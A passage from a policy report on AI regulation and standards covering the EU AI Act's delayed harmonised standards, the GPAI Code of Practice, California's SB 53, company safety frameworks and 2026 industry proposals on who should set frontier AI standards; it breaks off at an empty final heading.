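| Request | Commission | May 2023, replaced in June 2025 |
| Draft for enquiry | JTC 21 | October 2025 |
| End of the formal vote | National members of CEN and CENELEC | 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Citation in the Official Journal | Commission | 14 October 2026 |

The whole process took about 41 months. The Commission's own part at the end was fairly quick, at three months.

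### Why the standards were late

The Commission made its first request more than a year before the Act became law and set a deadline of April 2025, which JTC 21 missed. The second request moved the deadline to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation JTC 21 gave to national governments. The first high-risk rules were due to start that same month, so companies would have had almost no time to prepare even if every standard had been finished on time.

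JTC 21 told the governments that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that consensus took time, and that many of its experts had never drafted a standard before. The European Commission reports that about a dozen of its officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, two months before the original deadline, and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and structure, and how they fitted together.

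JTC 21's size probably contributed to the delay. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and knows the committee well, describes it as the largest and most inclusive that anyone in the standards community has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries. In an earlier article, Smith gave a more basic reason for the delay: the Commission had asked for standards on subjects that had no established methods. Roberts and Ziosi had this difficulty in mind when they advised formal standards bodies to keep to "trailing-edge" problems. JTC 21 couldn't limit itself to such problems because the law had already decided what it must cover.

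Harmonised standards have been late before. Smith cites the revision of a cement standard that lasted more than a decade, and suggests that AI may be slightly harder to standardise. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for some of their cybersecurity duties until 2025. Nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive outside assessment, whereas a standard would have let them assess their own products. AI providers could face similar costs if the remaining standards don't arrive in time.

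### The shortcut of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and agreed on exceptional measures aimed at making the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. First, a small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then see for information and final comments. Second, a draft that got a positive result at enquiry could skip the formal vote. JTC 21 would deal with any enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

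The second change is more drastic. Suppose a national delegation notices during the enquiry that a formula for measuring accuracy is wrong, but most countries vote for the draft anyway. JTC 21 could usually correct the formula before the formal vote, but under the shortcut the first edition would be published with the mistake. The Commission might notice and refuse to cite the standard, but then companies would have to wait for the next edition, and the shortcut would have saved little time.

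Smith reports "heated debates" among the committee's experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. He attributes them to a conflict between meeting the August 2026 deadline and producing sound standards with broad support. The drafting group would understandably annoy an expert who had spent three years negotiating a clause and then found that a few colleagues had rewritten it, with only one round of comments left.

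CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that it had consulted the groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. This is a good answer to the charge of secrecy, but it is less reassuring about how much influence commenters will have, because comments held over for the next edition can't change the one that companies will use first.

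EN 18286 apparently didn't need the shortcut, since CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records a formal vote that closed on 11 June. It is not yet clear whether the measures worked for the other standards. On 21 October the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updates, listed them all as still in development, which left CEN and CENELEC ten weeks to meet their own target.

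### What the Digital Omnibus changed

By then the EU had extended the deadlines. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the first high-risk rules were due to start.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
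| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation attributes the postponement to the late arrival of standards and other guidance, and to the slow creation of national authorities. The Commission had proposed that the rules apply some months after it confirmed that enough support was available, and by these dates at the latest. When the law took effect would then have depended, within limits, on how fast a standards committee worked. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so the rules will now apply in December 2027 whether or not JTC 21 has finished.

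If it hasn't, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, which also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so. It preferred to issue guidance for the gaps, and would reconsider only if it found the finished standards inadequate.

The delay may still have effects after the rules start. Under the Act's grace period, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before then can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A recruitment tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid obligations that a rival launched in January 2028 has to meet. Most AI products change often, so many of these exemptions should end fairly soon. But the rule gives companies a reason to launch early and put off improvements.

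### Why JTC 21 didn't adopt ISO/IEC 42001

The Commission says it prefers to use international standards where it can, but it decided that ISO/IEC 42001 would not satisfy Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. For quality management, adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would have saved JTC 21 much of this trouble, because the standard was already in use and CEN's agreement with ISO allows CEN to adopt international standards whole.

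The main obstacle was the definition of "risk". ISO ties risk to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 defines it as the combined probability and severity of harm, including interference with people's fundamental rights. The draft also uses "quality" more narrowly than ISO 9001, to mean compliance with the law rather than a broader concept that includes customers' expectations.

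These definitions affect what a company has to do. Suppose the software that ranks job applications tends to mark down people who took time off to care for a relative. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the provider's impact assessment should identify the problem, but the provider decides how much it matters and could conclude that few customers would object. Under the draft, the unfair treatment is itself the harm. To judge its severity, the provider must consider how many people it affects, whether it can be remedied, and whether it falls disproportionately on certain groups.

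The draft also requires a "strategy for regulatory compliance", which ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't. The provider must document how it will meet each of the Act's essential requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping. It can use a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, another standard or a solution of its own. It must also plan how to monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. One annex gives advice on consulting people the system affects. Another matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already follows that standard won't have to start again.

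EN 18286 covers a company's procedures and gives a presumption of conformity for quality management. Providers still have no harmonised standard for the accuracy, data quality or cybersecurity that those procedures are supposed to ensure, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything" seems overstated. Future standards on accuracy and robustness could set limits on errors or, like ISO/IEC 42001, let the provider set them.

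The Omnibus also allows all small and medium-sized companies to meet the quality management obligation in a simplified way, which makes the standard less important to some of the firms that might have wanted it most.

JTC 21 is preparing *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, a CEN-CENELEC guide to how the standards fit together. It will be a technical report in the formal sense, so it will contain no requirements and provide no presumption of conformity.

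### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

The Act's separate obligations for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. JTC 21 could hardly have written standards for them by then, and the Commission still hadn't requested any by October 2026. The Act provides for a code of practice instead. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with about 1,000 participants from AI companies, universities and civil society. Marta Ziosi, one of the vice-chairs, also co-wrote the interview study of AI standards and the memo comparing company frameworks with ISO's. Work started on 30 September 2024, and the experts released three drafts for comment. The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

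The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

A developer that follows this chapter writes a Safety and Security Framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it develops scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

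The developer then compares the results with risk tiers it defined in advance, mainly by what a model can do. It must explain why it considers a tier acceptable and leave a margin for error. If the risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards, or delay, restrict or withdraw the model. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report with its results and reasoning. If something goes seriously wrong afterwards, it must make a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

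Much of this comes from the companies' own frontier safety frameworks. The tiers resemble those frameworks' capability thresholds, and three of the four risks are close to the areas of concern that the Frontier Model Forum's members had roughly agreed on. As the Forum suggests, a developer can also do less work on a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed.

But the Code fills several of the gaps that Ziosi and colleagues found in the frameworks. Developers must justify their thresholds, estimate when they will reach the next one, and connect test results to the likelihood and severity of harm. They must also normally have independent outsiders test the model, unless it is similar to one already known to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The Forum's report on outside assessors had let developers decide whether to use them.

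The Code also covers in some detail how a company should organise itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one of the chapter's ten commitments, which requires a developer to assign specific people to oversee risks, own them, support and monitor the work, and provide assurance that it is effective. Those people need enough money, staff, information and computing power to do the job. The commitment reflects practice in other safety-critical industries, and the report adds a detailed checklist because developers needed more clarity about the requirements. The report came out in October 2026, 15 months after the Code, so some of the time the experts saved in drafting evidently went into interpretation later.

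Like ISO/IEC 42001, the Code lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. But the AI Office receives every developer's explanation of its limits and can ask why they differ from other developers' limits.

### What a signature is worth

More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

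A company that hasn't signed the Code must still obey the Act and show by other means that it has assessed and reduced the risks. It can also expect more questions from the AI Office. A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but this doesn't give it a presumption of conformity. The Commission can therefore object to safeguards it thinks are too weak without first rebutting a legal presumption in the signatory's favour.

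The Act originally allowed the Commission to approve the Code through an implementing act, which would have given it general validity across the EU. The Ombudsman asked about this in February 2026, when she opened an inquiry into the Code and the Commission's guidelines, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. The Omnibus removed the power in July. Parliament and the Council reasoned that such approval wasn't strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity.

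The Code could keep its present role for years. If the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models in January 2027 and they took as long as EN 18286, the Commission would cite the first one in mid-2030. JTC 21 has more experience now and might be faster, but the subject is also harder. Models that were at the frontier when the work began would be long out of date by the time the standards were finished.

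In the meantime, the Commission can enforce the underlying obligations. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that enforcement of the Act began on 2 August, and the Omnibus didn't postpone it for general-purpose models. The Commission can now fine providers of these models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code is therefore unusual among documents written outside the formal standards system, because a developer that breaks its commitments under the Code may also be breaking the law.

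### Closed committees and the Ombudsman's inquiry

EN 18286 now has legal effects, but the public can't find out who wrote it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained about this to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated JTC 21, and that people whose rights depend on the standards should know who the experts work for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

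The Commission replied that it doesn't hold this information. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert, but not who employs them. Under their rules, CEN and CENELEC keep working documents inside the committees and ask participants not to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent. The Commission added that publishing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially, since they are private organisations that earn money from standards.

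The Commission responded to the charge of dominance by citing a March 2025 questionnaire, which found that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is weak evidence against the charge because the Commission has no official statistics of its own, outsiders can't access the platform that holds the results, and a headcount doesn't show who did most of the drafting. An "independent" could also be a consultant with a technology company as a client, and the complainants wanted people to disclose such ties.

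Other interests are also actively represented. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on quality management and risk management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) records that ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU helps to pay for this. Its operating grants for all standards work average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions. Appia and the Frontier Model Forum have nothing comparable.

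The Commission also rejected the idea of applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said those rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and the committee would lose technical knowledge it needs. That is a fair objection to excluding people, but CEN and CENELEC could require experts to name their employers without excluding anyone.

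The law on access is clearer for finished standards. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The European Ombudsman's April letter to the Commission, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, notes that the Court had not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission's position is that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited. On that view, people have been entitled to see EN 18286 since 14 October, but not the record of how JTC 21 arrived at it.

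The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but she still thought the process should be more open. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the outcome two days later. The Commission can decline her suggestions, and most of the remaining drafts are probably too far advanced for any new rule to make much difference.

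### Industry influence on the Code

The Code's authors were easier to identify. The Commission named the 13 experts at the start, and anyone could read the drafts and see what had changed. But Corporate Europe Observatory criticised this process too, arguing with the German group LobbyControl in April 2025 that model developers had privileged access because they could attend separate workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups were limited to crowded general sessions. Some members of the European Parliament objected in particular that a later draft had moved discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights from the compulsory list to an optional one. The final Code tells developers to consider such risks, but doesn't include them among the four that every developer must assess.

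The separate workshops are easy to justify, because the developers would have to carry out the Code and only they could tell the chairs which tests were practicable before a release. They also didn't write the text themselves, as they do in the Frontier Model Forum. The finished chapter includes duties that companies had avoided in their own frameworks, such as explaining their thresholds to a regulator, and Meta disliked the result so much that it did not sign.

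Still, the Code was voluntary and the Commission wanted the biggest developers to sign it, so those developers could influence the text by hinting that they might refuse. JTC 21 is less exposed to this pressure, because a company can't stop a harmonised standard from gaining legal force by refusing to endorse it. It is hard to tell how much the threat changed the Code, since nobody outside the discussions knows what the experts would have written without it.

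More recent criticism concerns whether developers do what they promised. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter from three civil society organisations, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, calls on the Commission to follow up with its own evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

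The letter's signatories mainly object that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check these claims, including how much computing power a company has used and what its evaluations found. To do this, the AI Office would need technical staff like the British institute's. Unlike the institute, the Office can use the Act to demand access to a model when a developer won't volunteer it.

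## California's SB 53, which names standards and industry practice together

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and lets the state penalise them for breaking it. It gives officials no right like the one described above to demand access to a model. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

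A year earlier Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down promptly, as Moses recounts in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). Newsom then convened experts to work out a different policy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

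SB 53 mostly makes an existing voluntary practice mandatory. In the opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers noted that the major developers already published frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that some reported too little.

### What the law says about standards

The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, have to publish a framework. The framework must address "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. To count, the incident must be one in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits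 a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" ten matters, such as thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. The first matter listed is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

SB 53 lists national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices together, without ranking them, defining them or naming any document. An ISO/IEC standard that dozens of countries voted on therefore appears beside practices that AI companies have agreed on among themselves. ISO/IEC 42001 is clearly an international standard. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations of all kinds, would presumably count as a national one, although no formal standards body voted on it. The Frontier Model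 Forum's reports less clearly represent an industry consensus, since the Forum has six members and its reports often record how those members differ.

The word "approaches" loosens the duty further. A developer could probably comply by explaining that it had studied the AI risk management guidance in ISO/IEC 23894 and found it too general to use.

The law also offers no presumption of conformity, so a developer that fully followed ISO/IEC 42001 would gain no formal advantage if California's attorney general took it to court. The nearest equivalent applies only to reporting serious incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are about as strict as California's, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document. The state will treat it as complying with SB 53's reporting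 rules as long as it does, but failing to follow the document breaks state law. Voluntary guidance from NIST could therefore become binding on a developer that opted into it, but an ISO/IEC standard couldn't, because only federal documents qualify.

Standards may also affect which companies the law covers. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update definitions such as "frontier model" in line with technical developments and "widely accepted national and international standards". The department can't change the definitions itself, so a new threshold in an international standard would change the law's coverage only if the Legislature acted on it.

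### When a promise becomes enforceable

The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A voluntary document can therefore acquire legal force. If a developer writes that it will carry out the internal audits in ISO/IEC 42001 every six months and then skips one, it has broken the law, even though nothing obliged it to mention the standard. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

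The $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size. It is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. The EU could fine the same company up to €15 million.

More seriously, the rule rewards vagueness. One developer might promise to have outsiders test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, then skip the test once to meet a launch date. A competitor might promise only to consider outside testing and never arrange any. The first developer would have done far more outside testing, but only it would face a penalty.

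OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for SB 53, uses looser wording. It says the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", who could include independent evaluators. The law may not be the cause of this wording, since companies wrote this way before it existed. A developer also can't entirely hide a lack of outside testing, because with each new frontier model it must publish a report summarising the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

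### What OpenAI and xAI cite

OpenAI's framework also serves as its public summary for the EU Code of Practice, so one document shows how the company treats a European code, formal standards and industry advice. xAI has published two frameworks since SB 53 became law, at the end of December 2025 and in June 2026.

| Document or body | OpenAI | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Its approach is "informed by" the standard | Evaluates it in annual reviews |
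| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Its approach is "informed by" the guide | Evaluates it in annual reviews |
| EU Code of Practice | Uses it in rules for updating reports and correcting breaches | Borrows some of its terms |
| Frontier Model Forum | May use its feedback when identifying risks | Dropped from the sentence that cites standards |

A simple way to judge a citation is to ask whether removing it would change what the company has to do. If OpenAI removed its reference to ISO/IEC 42001, no test, threshold or approval in the framework would change. The same is true of the NIST guide and of METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies, which OpenAI also credits as an influence.

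Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its risk reports on its most capable models covered by the EU's rules. It can skip an update if, for example, a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under a test in the EU Code. OpenAI also promises that if it finds that it hasn't followed the Code, it will write and carry out a plan to fix this, but it makes no such promise about ISO/IEC 42001.

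Some formal standards do affect OpenAI's procedures, but they concern information security. The company says its security programme is aligned with ISO 27001 and three related standards on cloud services and privacy. The checks it lists include ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which accountants examine whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Business customers commonly ask their suppliers for both, so OpenAI had reason to obtain them without SB 53.

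OpenAI sets its own limits on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. The same definition appears in the company's earlier, voluntary Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes in its survey. SB 53 had more influence than the standards did, since OpenAI's definition of severe harm uses the law's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. But OpenAI refers to 50 deaths, while the law also counts serious injuries.

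xAI's citations are harder to follow. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) referred to the NIST guide, ISO/IEC 42001 and the Frontier Model Forum's best practices, giving "red-teaming protocols" as an example. In the matching sentence of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the Forum is gone. The company, which isn't a member of the Forum, says it evaluates the two remaining documents each year and integrates them into its "benchmarks and safeguards". ISO/IEC 42001 has no test questions or pass marks to integrate, so xAI would have to supply those itself.

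xAI may be attacking its own models exactly as it did before. Dropping a name from a sentence doesn't prove that anyone changed a test, just as including it didn't prove that anyone had adopted one. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify a material change to its framework within 30 days, but it doesn't spell out whether dropping a cited source counts as one.

### How much detail, and who checks it

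The fullest study of how to carry out the law is *Trust but Verify* (2026), published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and written by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 others. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that better rules would need. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) made a similar case a year earlier, calling the law a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency".

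The Carnegie report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Its general principle is that companies should design their own practices, because they have much of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies should then be able to verify the companies' claims about the risks and how well the practices work.

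By that principle, a framework needs enough detail for an outsider to check whether its statements are true. "Informed by ISO/IEC 42001" fails this test because no record could show that OpenAI was not informed by it. A statement that passed would name the part of the standard, the procedure that follows from it and the record the procedure produces. For example, a developer could say that it tests each model against criteria it wrote beforehand, and that an internal auditor who didn't run the tests reviews the results. An official could then ask to see the criteria, the dates and the auditor's notes. But a precise statement is also easier to violate, so a company's lawyers will probably resist it unless every competitor has to be equally precise.

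California doesn't yet have many people to do the checking. According to Carnegie's analysis, the state needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 relies on incident reports, whistleblower protections and the ban on misleading statements, and doesn't require audits. Developers can also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

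Two newer laws should help a little. SB 813 creates state-approved "independent verification organisations", and the state must set the approval criteria by 1 May 2027. According to Moses, a court may treat one of their audits as relevant to a developer's liability, but not as conclusive. This gives developers some legal credit for meeting a standard, which SB 53 doesn't offer. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029, with rules on their independence. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

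Three contributors to the report have since joined organisations it discusses: one author is at Anthropic, another is at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and a member of the report's advisory group is at OpenAI. They moved after finishing their work on the report, and people who understand frontier AI policy have few places to work. Still, anyone deciding how much to trust the companies may want to know about these moves.

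### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under such laws, the state asks developers what they do and lets them choose which standards to follow.

New York's legislature originally wanted to require more than SB 53 does. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the legislature's bill, the RAISE Act, for requiring reasonable safety protocols and barring companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. A duty to act reasonably could have given standards a larger role than a duty to describe them, because a court would need something to compare a company's conduct with, and published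 guidance would be an obvious choice.

Similar laws can still conflict in their details. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that states and countries disagree about key definitions and scope, and notes that such details have often held up legislation. A formal standard could at least supply common definitions, if lawmakers chose to use them.

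### Room to improve, or room to choose

AEI defends the flexible approach, arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Anthropic, which has to comply with SB 53, also favours "flexible, lightweight requirements that can adapt as consensus best practices emerge". The timing of recent guidance supports this view. The international network of AI institutes published its first advice for evaluators in July 2026, more than six months after SB 53 took effect. A developer could adopt that advice the next day, but if the law had listed approved documents, lawmakers would have had to amend it before the advice could count.

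But a developer can also ignore it, and each company is just as free to choose its own baseline. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with what people could do using the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind's threshold, as METR recorded it in December 2025, used a world without generative AI. Amazon's cyber threshold measures what a model adds to public research and tools, which improve every year. All three approaches are compatible with the law because it only requires a developer to say how it defines its thresholds.

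Under SB 53, a developer deciding what counts as a catastrophic risk can disregard information that is publicly available in much the same form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". The developer therefore can't dismiss dangerous instructions merely because a competitor's chatbot already provides them. This legal definition partly prevents the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about, without relying on any standard.

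The frameworks have become longer but not much stricter. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five developers, including OpenAI and xAI, had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It described them as having "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decision. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, but OpenAI's and Amazon's own wording supports its criticism.

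Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal law that would let agencies start formal standard-setting and require companies to follow the resulting standards, which could include the best of the industry's existing practices. Every developer would then be measured against the same standards, but would have to wait for them to be written. A milder option would be to make companies "comply or explain", as Britain does with its code for the boards of listed companies. California could name one reference document and let developers depart from it if they published their reasons. Practice could still improve without a new law, and readers could see which developers had departed from the document and where.

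Newsom now favours much stronger rules than those in SB 53. On 18 November 2026 his administration recommended that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

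These are proposals, and Moses notes that a Californian bill normally takes effect the January after it passes unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat it as urgent. The US Justice Department also has a task force targeting the state's AI laws. If the proposals pass and survive any federal challenge, California will need a baseline text. ISO/IEC 42001 has no thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the American frontier AI standard still seems to have no public draft, so the state may borrow much of its baseline from the frameworks it wants to replace.

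## Proposals by AI companies in 2026 for who should set frontier standards

California isn't the only place without a baseline text for frontier AI, and in 2026 three large companies proposed ways to produce one. OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) in early June. Anthropic (2026) followed eight days later with its Advanced AI Framework, written mainly for the US government. On 1 July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called in a newspaper article for an international forum led by the United States, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI* on 21 September, and Microsoft published *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) in December.

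| Proposal | Who would write the standards | Who would check | Could a failed test stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | Congress would set the duties, and the US testing centre would develop the methods with the companies | The centre and private assessors | No |
| Anthropic, June | The US government, on the model of aviation rules | Qualified third parties | Yes, a government agency could block or withdraw the model |
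| Altman, July | A US-led forum of governments, technical experts and others | The forum would analyse capabilities and risks | Not directly, but those who broke the rules could lose access to the technology |
| OpenAI, September | National and international bodies, with the United States in the lead | Coordinated evaluations and incident reports | Only if governments gave the standards that force |
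| Microsoft, December | Governments, building on industry practice | Developers, third parties and, for the most advanced models, governments | Yes, if legislators granted the powers Microsoft proposes |

### Tests with and without a veto

OpenAI and Anthropic both want compulsory tests before release, but they disagree about what should follow a bad result. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the American testing centre, then still called CAISI, would evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards. The centre could not "approve or block deployments", according to the blueprint as quoted in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* by the blogger Mowshowitz.

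The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the blueprint clause by clause in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It found that OpenAI had described the quick legal changes, above all the replacement of state laws, in far more detail than the tests and thresholds that everything else depends on. Congress could therefore override laws such as SB 53 before a replacement was ready. The institute also pointed out that a developer could release its model if the centre missed its deadline. If the centre had 30 days and its biology tests took 40, the public could be using the model for ten days before the results arrived. This is a realistic worry because the centre is so small.

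The policy analyst Dean Ball defended the blueprint, Mowshowitz reports. Ball thinks a civilian agency working mostly in the open is less likely to become a licensing office than the White House's classified scheme. Mowshowitz adds that a formal veto may matter less than it seems, because the government would step in if a result were alarming enough, and the big developers would cooperate. That is plausible for an extreme result, but a developer with a borderline result could go ahead, and borderline results will probably be more common.

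Anthropic's plan would let a government agency veto models, a power that OpenAI's plan does not include. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, outside testers would examine four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. The agency could then block a model or withdraw one already on sale. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares this with the US Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft before they fly.

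AI testers, unlike aviation inspectors, have no agreed failure rate to work with. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are no agreed ways to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. The institute was discussing OpenAI's blueprint, but the problem is bigger for Anthropic's framework, which would let test results block a model's release. A wrong result could then keep a harmless model off the market or give a dangerous one official approval.

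Microsoft's position is closer to Anthropic's. It wants government testing to be mandatory for models at "the true frontier", and it wants legislators to set out in advance what officials may do about the results. Officials could begin by asking for more information or tests, then attach conditions to a release, and in serious cases restrict a developer's access to computing power.

Altman's forum would rely on a different incentive, since only countries and companies that followed its rules would get the technology. This might work on a country that depends on American models, but it would have much less effect on China, which makes its own. Altman cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, but SiliconANGLE points out that the agency's inspectors can walk through an enrichment plant, whereas outsiders see little of what happens inside a data centre.

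### What would be left for ISO and IEC

None of the five proposals would put ISO and IEC in charge. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the American testing centre would develop the tests, and SC 42 could do little more than adopt them afterwards. Altman's forum would set "accepted standards" itself, so it would compete directly with SC 42, but it would not have SC 42's rule that each country has one vote.

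Anthropic's and Microsoft's plans leave more room for formal standards. If the law required "qualified" testers, someone would have to define the qualifications, as ISO and IEC already do for certifiers and laboratories in other fields. Microsoft wants countries to use compatible test specifications and rules on evidence, so that one government can accept an assessment done for another. A developer could then avoid repeating the same biology test in each country.

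OpenAI's September text is more favourable to formal standards than the company's other two proposals. In it, OpenAI called for complementary national and international frontier standards, common measurements and incident-reporting protocols. But it also wanted the United States to lead, which would be difficult because the country has only one vote in SC 42. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that the text appeared days before Altman was due to brief the UN Security Council.

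Under these proposals, ISO and IEC would supply shared definitions, report formats and qualifications, while governments or a new forum would decide how much danger is acceptable.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

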